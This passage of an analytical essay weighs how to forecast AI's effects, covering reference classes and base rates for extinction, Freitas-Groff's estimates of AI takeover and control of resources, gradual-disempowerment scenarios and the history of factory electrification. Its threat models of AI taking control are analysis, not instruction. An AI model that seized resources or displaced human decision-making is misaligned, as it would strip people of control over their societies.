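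AgentMa describes three moves that protect such answers from evidence. The believer says superintelligence belongs to no group of past cases, assumes that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and describes the system so vaguely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way suits the argument. Nothing present systems do can then count against the claim. AgentMa thinks this explains how well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1% or 50%.

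If a claim and its rival fit every possible observation equally well, every likelihood ratio between them is 1, so no observation can raise or lower support for the claim relative to its rival.

A commenter, Vivek S, defends a more modest use of theory. He thinks the history of other technologies is a good guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI but a poor guide to whether AI could do all office work. Electricity and television never did all of it, but there was no clear way they could have, whereas AI already does some office tasks.

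The strongest reply to AgentMa develops this point. A person who says that AI is different should name the feature that makes it different, explain why the earlier outcome depended on that feature's absence, and say what we should see if they are right. For example, factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned them around electric motors. Someone who expects AI to spread faster might say that AI can do much of the redesigning. In that case, firms with better AI should reorganise sooner than similar firms with worse AI, and the gap should grow as AI improves. If no gap appears after several generations of AI, the claim has failed.

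The claim that AI will improve itself recursively, by helping to build better AI, has already faced a test of this kind. In May 2026 AgentMa wrote that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement. People who expect it had predicted that research would speed up first. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is uncertain but fits that prediction, and it could have contradicted it. The claim that "a superintelligence would find a way round any limit" implies no testable prediction, and AgentMa's objection to it stands.

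AgentMa's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so people reasoning from their armchairs about an unprecedented machine will probably do worse. AgentMa also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who argued about the working class and the laws of history but missed what Patel considers more important to economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and entrepreneurs. People who debate AI may be asking the wrong questions too. Both points are reasons to distrust any detailed forecast, including a confident one that little will change.

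### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that some AI scenarios hardly allow for people to revolt, as the revolutionaries expected them to. He examines two accounts of catastrophe without a sudden AI takeover. The first, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), introduced the term "gradual disempowerment". In Jedlička's summary, humans lose influence over several connected parts of society as AI becomes more capable than human experts, and the loss is effectively irreversible. AI replaces people in work and economic decisions, its content transforms culture, and it governs a state without democratic participation. In the second account, by Kasirzadeh (2025), smaller harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights, accumulate until together they cause an irreversible collapse.

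Jedlička's main objection is that in these accounts the harms reinforce one another and nothing counteracts them. He finds this hard to reconcile with history. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that AI companies use for training. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a movement of people who have lost work or autonomy. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge because their institutions differ so much.

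Jedlička grants that both accounts discuss ways of governing AI. He also reports that Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolution and assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold it off. The best reply builds on that assumption. Protest tends to work when powerful people need the protesters. The Hollywood studios needed writers, so a strike cost them money. An employer whose AI does the writing doesn't need the strikers back, and a government that gets its revenue and its policing from machines has less reason to listen to anyone.

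A lot therefore depends on whether people organise while they are still hard to replace. Jedlička argues that resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment unlikely. In his favour, the workers whom AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. But he gives no probabilities, and he allows that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Taking resistance into account widens the range of possible futures, but it doesn't show that they end better.

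### Predictions that change what happens

Jedlička thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could disrupt society before any such AI exists. This is an example of reflexivity, the tendency of a published prediction to change what it predicts. He gives the sociologist Robert Merton's classic illustration, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

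The computer industry provides a documented case. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps, which gave chipmakers and their suppliers targets and deadlines for keeping up the pace. Nordmann observes that Moore's Law became roughly self-fulfilling in this way. Physics still had to allow the doubling, but the curve stayed steady partly because companies were carrying out a plan. Using it to show that technology in general advances on a smooth exponential means extrapolating to fields where nobody has agreed on a plan.

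Predictions can also lead people to act in different ways. Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. He later recalled wanting to keep his patent secret because he knew from Wells what the idea could lead to. But he also co-wrote the letter urging Roosevelt to act.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. If governments respond with safeguards and no catastrophe follows, some people will say that the warning worked and others that it was false. The absence of a catastrophe fits both views, so researchers would have to find out whether the safeguards stopped anything, for example by looking at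 attempted misuse or at similar systems without safeguards.

### When proof would come too late

Most people who raise these objections ask for better evidence. The usual reply is that direct evidence of some harms comes too late to be useful. Suppose two governments need five years to develop a way to check each other's compliance with a pause in AI development, and the first clear sign of danger comes two years before they lose the chance to act. To finish in time, they have to start three years before that sign appears. In general, people can wait for a warning only if it will leave them enough time to respond.

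Bareis and colleagues treat talk of a closing window as a rhetorical device that puts pressure on the audience. It can be, but whether the window is real depends on how long remains before AGI arrives and how long safeguards take to build, and people can try to estimate both. Yudkowsky, in one of the works they reviewed, suggests that clear evidence of AGI may appear only in the last two years before it arrives. If he is right, people will have to start building any safeguard that takes longer than two years while the evidence is still weaker.

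Slow harms can create the same problem. Jedlička mentions fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after economies had come to depend on them. Roache's example was bacteria that resist every antibiotic. King and colleagues reply that resistance was already making infections deadlier, so doctors had current evidence to act on. Their point helps Roache's case as much as their own, because the early deaths are also a warning of something worse, and small early warnings make a danger much easier to prepare for.

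A weakness of the argument from timing is that it works equally well for invented dangers. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If they had been right, direct evidence would have come too late. But physicists had indirect evidence that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. Superhuman AI has no precedent this close, so anyone who wants to judge the danger in advance has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count as evidence.

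## Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone groups a new case, and a base rate is how often some outcome occurred in that set. Car insurers, for example, set premiums using the accident records of similar drivers. But every case belongs to many classes, and their base rates can be very different.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo at which most of the spectators sneaked in. In a version with slightly different numbers, 1,000 people attend and 20 of them paid. Ten spectators are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he sneaked in is 98% if we group him with all the spectators, 33% if we group him with the Canadians and 10% if we group him with the Scouts. All three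 figures are correct, and the data don't show which one to use for Alfred.

The logician John Venn described this reference class problem in 1866. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but this doesn't help with Alfred. His narrowest class, Canadian former Scouts, contains nobody else, and neither of the two broader classes contains the other. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who define probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because they still need a reason to believe 10% rather than 33%. He suggests treating every probability as conditional on a description, so that "10% for a Scout" and "33% for a Canadian" don't contradict each other. That removes the paradox, but a ticket inspector deciding whether to stop Alfred still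 has to choose which probability to use.

The reference class problem shrinks when people make many predictions and check them, as Roth and Tolbert show. Suppose two hospital models disagree about which patients will return within 12 weeks. The hospital can track the patients on whom the models differ most. If one model gave these patients an average chance of 60% and the other 20%, the share who return can't match both predictions, so the hospital will learn that at least one model was wrong and can correct it. Nobody can do this for a single patient, or for the first arrival of transformative AI.

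### Where the outside view worked

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a new course for Israeli high schools, a story Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. The members wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken between seven and ten years. He also thought that the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the course.

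The expert had based his first forecast on the details of the project itself (the inside view) and his second on the record of similar projects (the outside view). Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame overoptimistic forecasts on the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios. Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's survey was informal and not up to scientific standards. Construction provides better evidence.

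Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, reports that railways cost on average 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. He recommends finding a class of completed projects, working out how their overruns were distributed, and placing the new project in that distribution. Of 172 completed roads, 80% overran by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore add 32% to the estimate, and one who accepts even odds should add 15%.

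In 2004 consultants applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million had an 80% chance. The city opened a single line along much of the same route in 2014, at a cost of more than £770 million.

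One tram line can't discredit an 80% estimate, and the wider record is better. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% after it. Britain also beat its target for finishing projects within budget, while the United States, which hadn't adopted the method, would have missed it. The forecasts improved, but the building didn't necessarily improve. A road that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million, but only about 5% over a budget of £132 million.

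In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mixed but mostly favorable results. Iceland's road agency had little to gain from the method because its forecasts were already accurate. In a study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some that lost money, but also some that were worth building. Several researchers attribute overruns mainly to the complexity of large projects rather than to optimism. A planner can use the base rate without knowing which explanation is right, as long as whatever caused the past overruns is still present.

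In construction, the process that produces cost overruns is usually stable. Flyvbjerg had cost records covering 70 years, and forecasts had not become more accurate in that time. He also had many similar projects with recorded costs. The outside view, which forecasts a case from the results of similar ones, worked because there were plenty of similar cases, a stable process and a measured outcome. A forecaster who lacks these conditions can't assume it will work as well.

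Flyvbjerg's *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues that physically unique railways are still statistically similar, since they tend to cost more and attract fewer passengers than planned. Project managers nevertheless often say that their own project is unique. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he cites research in which managers who considered their projects unique performed significantly worse than others. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) traces the mistake to confusing what is new locally with what is new everywhere. For example, trams were new to modern Edinburgh, but many other cities had already built them.

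Like Edinburgh, an insurance company installing its first AI system for handling claims is doing something new to it but not to others. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, IT projects exceed their budgets by 73% on average, which gives the insurer's managers a reasonable starting point. But AI that outperforms people at nearly every task would be new everywhere. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar.

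### Base rates for human extinction

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to find base rates for the most extreme outcome anyway. He collected classes to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong and worked out how often each had led to extinction or something comparable. Depending on how he interpreted and combined them, he got a probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The individual estimates vary even more:

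| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest 50-year estimate | Highest | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New dominant species | Animals that died out after a more capable species appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions | Threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars and meat, drugs withdrawn from sale | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
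| Present AI systems | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Some of these classes are much weaker than others. A faulty airbag that leads to a car recall is a far smaller failure than extinction, so a high recall rate provides little evidence about the risk of extinction. Freitas-Groff describes his work on AI incidents as fitting a square peg into a round hole, because at most a few dozen of those incidents had killed anyone. Asteroids have a well-studied base rate, but they don't pursue goals or react to what people do.

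The class of past inventions shows how the method works when the outcome has never occurred. If the base rate were simply the number of extinctions divided by the number of threatening inventions, it would be zero, which is too confident after a handful of cases. Freitas-Groff instead starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard choice for an unknown probability. It has the same effect as adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is:

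0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven inventions give 0.5 / 8, or 6.25%, and 80 give 0.5 / 81, or about 0.6%. His estimates span roughly this range because he counted the same history in different ways. He got about 80 when he listed individual inventions for which he could construct a story ending in extinction. When he grouped them into broad categories, he got about nine, for an estimate of 5%. He also took the share of today's emerging technologies that might plausibly cause extinction and applied it to the past, which gave about seven.

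The choice matters even more to someone comparing two hypotheses. Suppose one person thinks that each threatening invention has a 1% chance of causing extinction and another thinks it has a 10% chance. Surviving seven has a probability of 93% on the first view and 48% on the second, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Surviving 80 has a probability of 45% on the first view and 0.02% on the second, a ratio of about 2,000. The same human history is therefore either weak or very strong evidence against the second view, depending on how many inventions are counted as threatening.

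Freitas-Groff thinks this class gives estimates that are too high. The formula gives 50% when there are no inventions on the list, and it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived. The estimates may also be too low. If one of these inventions had killed everybody, nobody would be left to make the list, so anyone who makes it will find no extinctions, however lucky the survivors were.

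### Who counts as a member

People who worry about AI often cite what humans did to other animals. Freitas-Groff uses an estimate that half of all megafauna species, the largest land animals, died out after humans reached them. If humans are the only species that counts as newly dominant, the base rate is 50%. But gorillas and chimpanzees are also more intelligent than most animals, and as far as he knows they have driven no species to extinction. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

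The base rate of extinction also depends on which species are counted. On current trends, about 16% of all mammal species will be extinct within 100 years, a much smaller share than among the megafauna. On islands, each predatory mammal that people introduced raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters didn't raise it at all. Humans are large and breed slowly, as mammoths did, but there are eight billion of them and they live almost everywhere. We can't tell which of these traits matter by counting extinct species, so choosing a reference class for humans takes judgment.

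The megafauna died out over tens of thousands of years, so their extinction doesn't directly provide a figure for the next 50. Freitas-Groff assumed that AI would act faster than humans did. He calculated how much computing would correspond to 50 years of human activity, then gave equal weight to this estimate and to ordinary time. The conversion is reasonable if AI's effects speed up as computing does, but it comes from a theory about AI and not from the fossil record, so the estimate now depends on an inside view.

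He also looked for base rates of control, which matter more than base rates of extinction for most questions about work and politics. His classes suggest that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans. One class is inventions that might have seemed capable of transforming the world, and about 18% of them did. If every historic invention counts, the figure drops to about 1%. Another class is governments and companies, which are more capable than any individual and hold a large share of the world's assets. But people own companies and elect many governments, and they might have no such claim on an AI.

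### The case against any class

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the use of reference classes for societies transformed by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they place predictions on a spectrum according to how closely the past resembles the case at hand. A coin toss is at one end. Car accidents come next, since the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are further along. In 2015, forecasters could have grouped a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI is so far beyond these cases that it has no usable reference class.

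Narayanan and Kapoor consider animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, and find that none is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers, by contrast, can extrapolate to an asteroid impact larger than any they have seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no such relationship between small AI accidents and human extinction.

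In a reply to their essay, the Metaculus product manager adds that many of the gravest risks lack a clear reference class and that people have to reason about them anyway. Nuclear war is one such risk. The nuclear policy expert James Acton has compared forecasting it to predicting a modern American election from elections held before 1804, when the electoral system changed. He still considered the attempt worthwhile, partly because it makes forecasters ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds. The product manager also points out that critics who call a risk "negligible" are making a vaguer estimate themselves.

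This reply is a good defence of estimating, but not of base rates. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%, and two weeks before the invasion they put it at about 70%. They were responding to news from the border more than to a count of past invasions. The reply and the argument it answers could both be right. Forecasters may be able to say something useful about AI even if no class of past cases supplies the figure.

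Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the proposed reference classes provide little evidence about whether superintelligent AI will arrive, but some of them are relevant to what happens afterwards. The fate of the megafauna is evidence about how a more capable newcomer treats those already there, even though it can't show that a newcomer is coming. A reference class can inform one step of an argument while the other steps rest on different evidence. The estimate for the whole argument is then only as good as its weakest step, and a government that publishes the estimate should identify that step.

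### Reference class tennis

When people disagree about AI, each side can usually find a reference class that suits it, and forecasters call the resulting exchange reference class tennis. One side cites the animals that humans wiped out, and the other cites the many predictions of the end of the world, all of which have failed so far. The second side objects that AI isn't an animal, and the first objects that the people who made those predictions had no evidence.

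*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster, shows that the choice of reference class depends on a theory even in ordinary forecasting. Its example is how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Men in his country live to 68 on average. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators, dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who saw Libya's ruler die after giving up his nuclear programme, though Kim is the only member of that last class. A demographer and a political scientist would choose different classes because they have different ideas about what is likely to kill him.

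For AI, the essay guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would choose technologies that people called revolutionary but that had not yet attracted much investment, and that Yudkowsky might choose the evolution of intelligence, greatly sped up. AI has attracted an enormous amount of investment since the essay appeared in 2020, so it no longer fits the class the essay attributes to Hanson, which shows that a case can stop fitting a reference class while people are still arguing about the base rate.

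*The Outside View isn't magic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a good explanation ends arguments about which reference class a case belongs to. Its example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, the schools find ways to raise scores without teaching better. The law works through people who can distort the figures and gain by doing so. Once we know this, we don't need to argue about whether a central bank trying to raise national output belongs in the same class as the minister. A shoe factory gains nothing from faking its sales to influence interest rates, so the law doesn't apply to the bank.

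The same approach would help with animal extinctions. If the megafauna died because people hunted them for food, the parallel with AI is weak, since AI systems don't need food. If they died because people used land and prey without regard for what else depended on them, the parallel is closer. Freitas-Groff prefers the second, more general description. Anyone who uses this reference class should have to defend their choice of description, because the exact percentage of species lost matters much less once the cause is settled.

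Kokotajlo wants people to stop saying "outside view" and instead name the method they are using. He found that they used the term for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Some people called one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive an outside view, while others called it an inside view. He objects that the evidence for reference classes, such as their record with construction projects, makes other methods seem respectable even though nobody has tested them in the same way.

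One objection to the proposal is that most people still neglect past cases, and dropping the term could make this worse. A milder remedy would be to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. But Kokotajlo's rule adds only a few words, as in "My reference class is large IT projects", and it lets a listener ask why the speaker chose that class.

Yudkowsky's test for a reference class is whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. If it does, he calls the argument an analogy. Edinburgh's tram passes the test because it was no more unusual than the other railways on the list. AI fails when the class is primates, since a human has far more in common with a lemur than with an AI. An analogy can still be good evidence, but its strength depends on the details of the comparison rather than the number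 of cases.

### Averaging over several classes

Forecasters who can't choose between reference classes often use several and average the results. *Multitudinous outside views* recommends using several models. Freitas-Groff did this formally, giving the most weight to new dominant species, less to known extinction threats and little to the rest. He published his spreadsheet so that others could try different weights.

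The type of average matters as much as the weights. Freitas-Groff's overall 50-year figure is 3.75% with an ordinary weighted average and 0.03% with a geometric mean. To see why, suppose one reference class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%. Their ordinary average is about 5%, because the smaller figure hardly affects it. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced each zero with the next lowest estimate.

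The ordinary average makes sense if we think one class is right but don't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 10% and a 50% chance that it is 0.001%, the overall risk is about 5%. The geometric mean makes sense if we think both figures are rough measurements of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The comparisons to asteroids and extinct mammoths look more like rival descriptions of AI than repeated measurements of it, which favours the ordinary average. But that average depends mostly on how much weight the most alarming class deserves, which the two sides already disagreed about.

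Averaging across classes, however many there are, also can't remove an error they all share. Every case on the list comes from a world in which humans were the most capable decision makers or had not yet appeared. If this kept past risks low, each class will understate the risk from AI.

### How much weight a base rate deserves

A base rate deserves a lot of weight when people who disagree about the outcome would still agree on the reference class. Some questions in the debate about transformed societies come close to this, such as how long large firms take to replace their software and how often governments finish retraining programmes on schedule. There are many past cases, the outcomes are on record, and the organisations involved will be much the same for some years. Someone who expects a faster result should explain what has changed, for example that AI now writes most of the software.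 Even then, the old figure is a starting point for the estimate.

A base rate deserves less weight the fewer cases it rests on and the more the outcome has to be redefined to make them fit. The growth of the whole world economy, for instance, is a single record, not a set of independent cases. Human extinction lacks nearly every condition that makes a base rate useful. There are no past cases, people count the near misses differently, and the process that produced those near misses may not continue.

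The wide range of Freitas-Groff's estimates means that the historical record doesn't determine a figure, so anyone who offers a precise one must have based it on something else. The range isn't a firm limit either, since another researcher could extend it downwards by adding failed prophecies, or upwards by counting only humans as a dominant species.

Even a wide range of base rates lets us calculate how strong the other evidence must be. Someone who starts from 4% and ends up 90% sure that AI will cause extinction needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 216, since the odds have to rise from 1:24 to 9:1. Someone who starts from 0.03% needs a ratio of about 30,000. A skeptic who starts from 4% and ends up at one in a million needs evidence that is about 40,000 times as probable if AI won't cause extinction as if it will. Neither side can get ratios this large from base rates.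 Both tend to look for them in the details of how AI works, or in a single past event that they think resembles it unusually closely.

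## Historical analogies

A historical analogy is an argument that AI will resemble a past case in one respect because the two are alike in others. It usually rests on a single case, so its strength depends on why that case turned out as it did.

Suppose a café closed because its landlord doubled the rent, and a bakery is moving in with the same awning, street and landlord. Only the landlord gives the baker a reason to worry, because the awning and the street had nothing to do with the closure. If the baker has signed a ten-year lease at a fixed rent, the landlord is no longer a reason to worry.

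The philosopher Mary Hesse set out this logic in the 1960s. She distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal connections within each. Shared features support a further similarity only if they helped to cause it in the known case. In a 2010 book on analogical arguments, Paul Bartha required anyone who uses one to explain how the shared features produced the outcome in the known case. He also required that nothing we know about the new case break that connection, as the fixed rent does.

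Many comparisons with AI fail because they don't show that the shared feature caused the historical outcome. For example, people call AI the new electricity because both have uses in every industry. That similarity is real, but it is evidence about the pace of change only if electricity changed industry slowly because it had so many uses.

### Korea, Vietnam and a list of differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught history to American officials at Harvard, recommended writing down how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before drawing a lesson from it.

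In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send large numbers of troops to South Vietnam. His advisers often compared it with South Korea, which the United States had defended against a communist invasion from the north in 1950. George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, had listed the differences in an October 1964 memo. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and the support of dozens of countries. South Korea had a stable government and an army willing to fight. The enemy had crossed the border in a mass invasion, while the war in South Vietnam was largely an insurgency.

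The differences Ball pointed out mattered more than the similarities the advisers cited, because they concerned why the defence of South Korea had worked. An army can push an invader back over a border, but not guerrillas who live in the villages.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the records of the Johnson administration's decisions on Vietnam in *Analogies at War* (1992). He concluded that leaders reasoned with analogies and did not only use them to persuade the public. Johnson and his advisers took from Korea the lesson that intervention could succeed, but also that going too far could bring China into the war, as it had in 1950. Khong argues that this helps explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing and a build-up of troops over a harsher campaign. He also found that officials tended to choose cases that were superficially similar and to keep using them after colleagues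 had pointed out the differences.

### How factories electrified

The best-known analogy for slow technological change is the electric motor. Paul David made it famous in 1990 by using it to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories were powered before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the work called for a different order.

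American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Most early adopters replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine and got rid of the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

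American factories took more than four decades to switch from steam to electric power. Steam still supplied about 80% of the power for machinery in 1900, and electric motors reached 78% in 1929. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Cheaper energy can't explain much of this faster growth, because energy made up at most about 3% of production costs.

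David and Wright think the surge came from the new electrified factories and the new labour market together. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and worked harder to keep their workers.

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state reports from North Carolina to study electrification in individual factories. The share of textile producers using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. When a cotton mill electrified, its output per worker rose by about 10% relative to mills that didn't. More machinery and power explain little of this gain, so Damron attributes it mainly to reorganisation, though the reports don't show how owners arranged their machines.

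Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also more productive than those that kept some steam or water power, which fits the idea that old equipment limited productivity. This comparison is weaker, because better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely. The average North Carolina mill gained when it converted, which qualifies the popular account that early adopters gained almost nothing. Part of the national delay therefore came from mills converting late.

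Between them, David and Wright and Damron identify five causes of that delay:

- Old plant: steam and water-powered factories still worked, and it often didn't pay to scrap them.
- Supply: electricity was expensive until about 1914–17 and hard to get in many places. North Carolina factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use it, but those 30 to 70 km away were no more likely to than factories even further off.
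- Finance: corporations electrified more often than partnerships or sole owners, mainly because they had more capital.
- Reorganisation: owners had to rethink the building, the order of work and people's jobs.
- Law and politics: power companies could build regional networks only after they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns.

### Which causes carry over to AI

In an April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor infer slow change from cases like this. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. He sees separate speed limits on inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people to use it, and adapting organisations and laws. In a conversation published by O'Reilly, he called adaptation the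 slowest step.

Supply and finance held back factories much more than they hold back AI. Anyone with an internet connection can try many new models on the day of release, often without paying. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this when they restated their view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people don't necessarily use the tools available to them. After ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day.

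OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure for free accounts and said it rose to 7% within days of the release of GPT-5, which automatically selects when to use reasoning. A badly designed menu had therefore caused some of what looked like slow human learning.

Old equipment is a smaller obstacle for office work, since AI runs on computers that firms already own, but it still matters where systems are hard to replace. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. At the other extreme, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, reports that some software companies now write very little code by hand, and that AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

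The need to reorganise applies better to AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A year later, the US Census Bureau's business survey found that just under 10% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4% in autumn 2023. AI companies are now trying to speed up the process. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit AI into their work. Similarly, from 1905 the Southern Power Company invested in cotton mills so that it could sell them electricity.

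Laws and professional rules carry over too, even as models improve. A doctor who relies on a chatbot is still liable for malpractice. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Those figures are old by the standards of AI, but the liability remains. Programmers face fewer such rules and can often test the AI's work within minutes, which may be why their industry has changed so quickly.

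Electrification is therefore a good reason to expect many organisations to change more slowly than AI improves. But it gives little reason to expect the change to take forty years, because some of that time was due to supply and finance, which are much smaller obstacles now.

Even for electricity, the delay varied between countries. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country that starts later can adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Similarly, an insurance company can copy a rival's AI system if it can find out how the rival uses it.

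The spread of computers in the 1990s closely matched the spread of electric motors a century earlier. David, who did most to popularise the comparison, warned with Wright that the match could be a coincidence. They also warned that nobody could predict the computer's future from the motor's history, because that future depended on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make.

### The dispute over "normal"

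*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about pace, and concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting AI, not about AI itself. Earlier technologies helped people to think and act, while AI can do the thinking itself, so a slow start could still lead to a much larger change. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers the size of a change from its speed.

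The reply is less convincing when it argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better precedents because they spread within years. Individuals can start using these technologies without an institution such as a hospital having to reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in AI as Normal Technology about ChatGPT's record early growth, and add that ChatGPT took roughly a year to gain its second 100 million users.

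Other readers dispute the label "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and asks how such a technology could be normal.

*AI as Normal Technology* restates the position in a form that is broader and harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that its core is a causal claim: AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. They call this almost a tautology for anyone who shares their outlook. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, which amounts to giving news about capabilities a likelihood ratio of 1. That leaves evidence about deployment, which the two camps also interpret differently.

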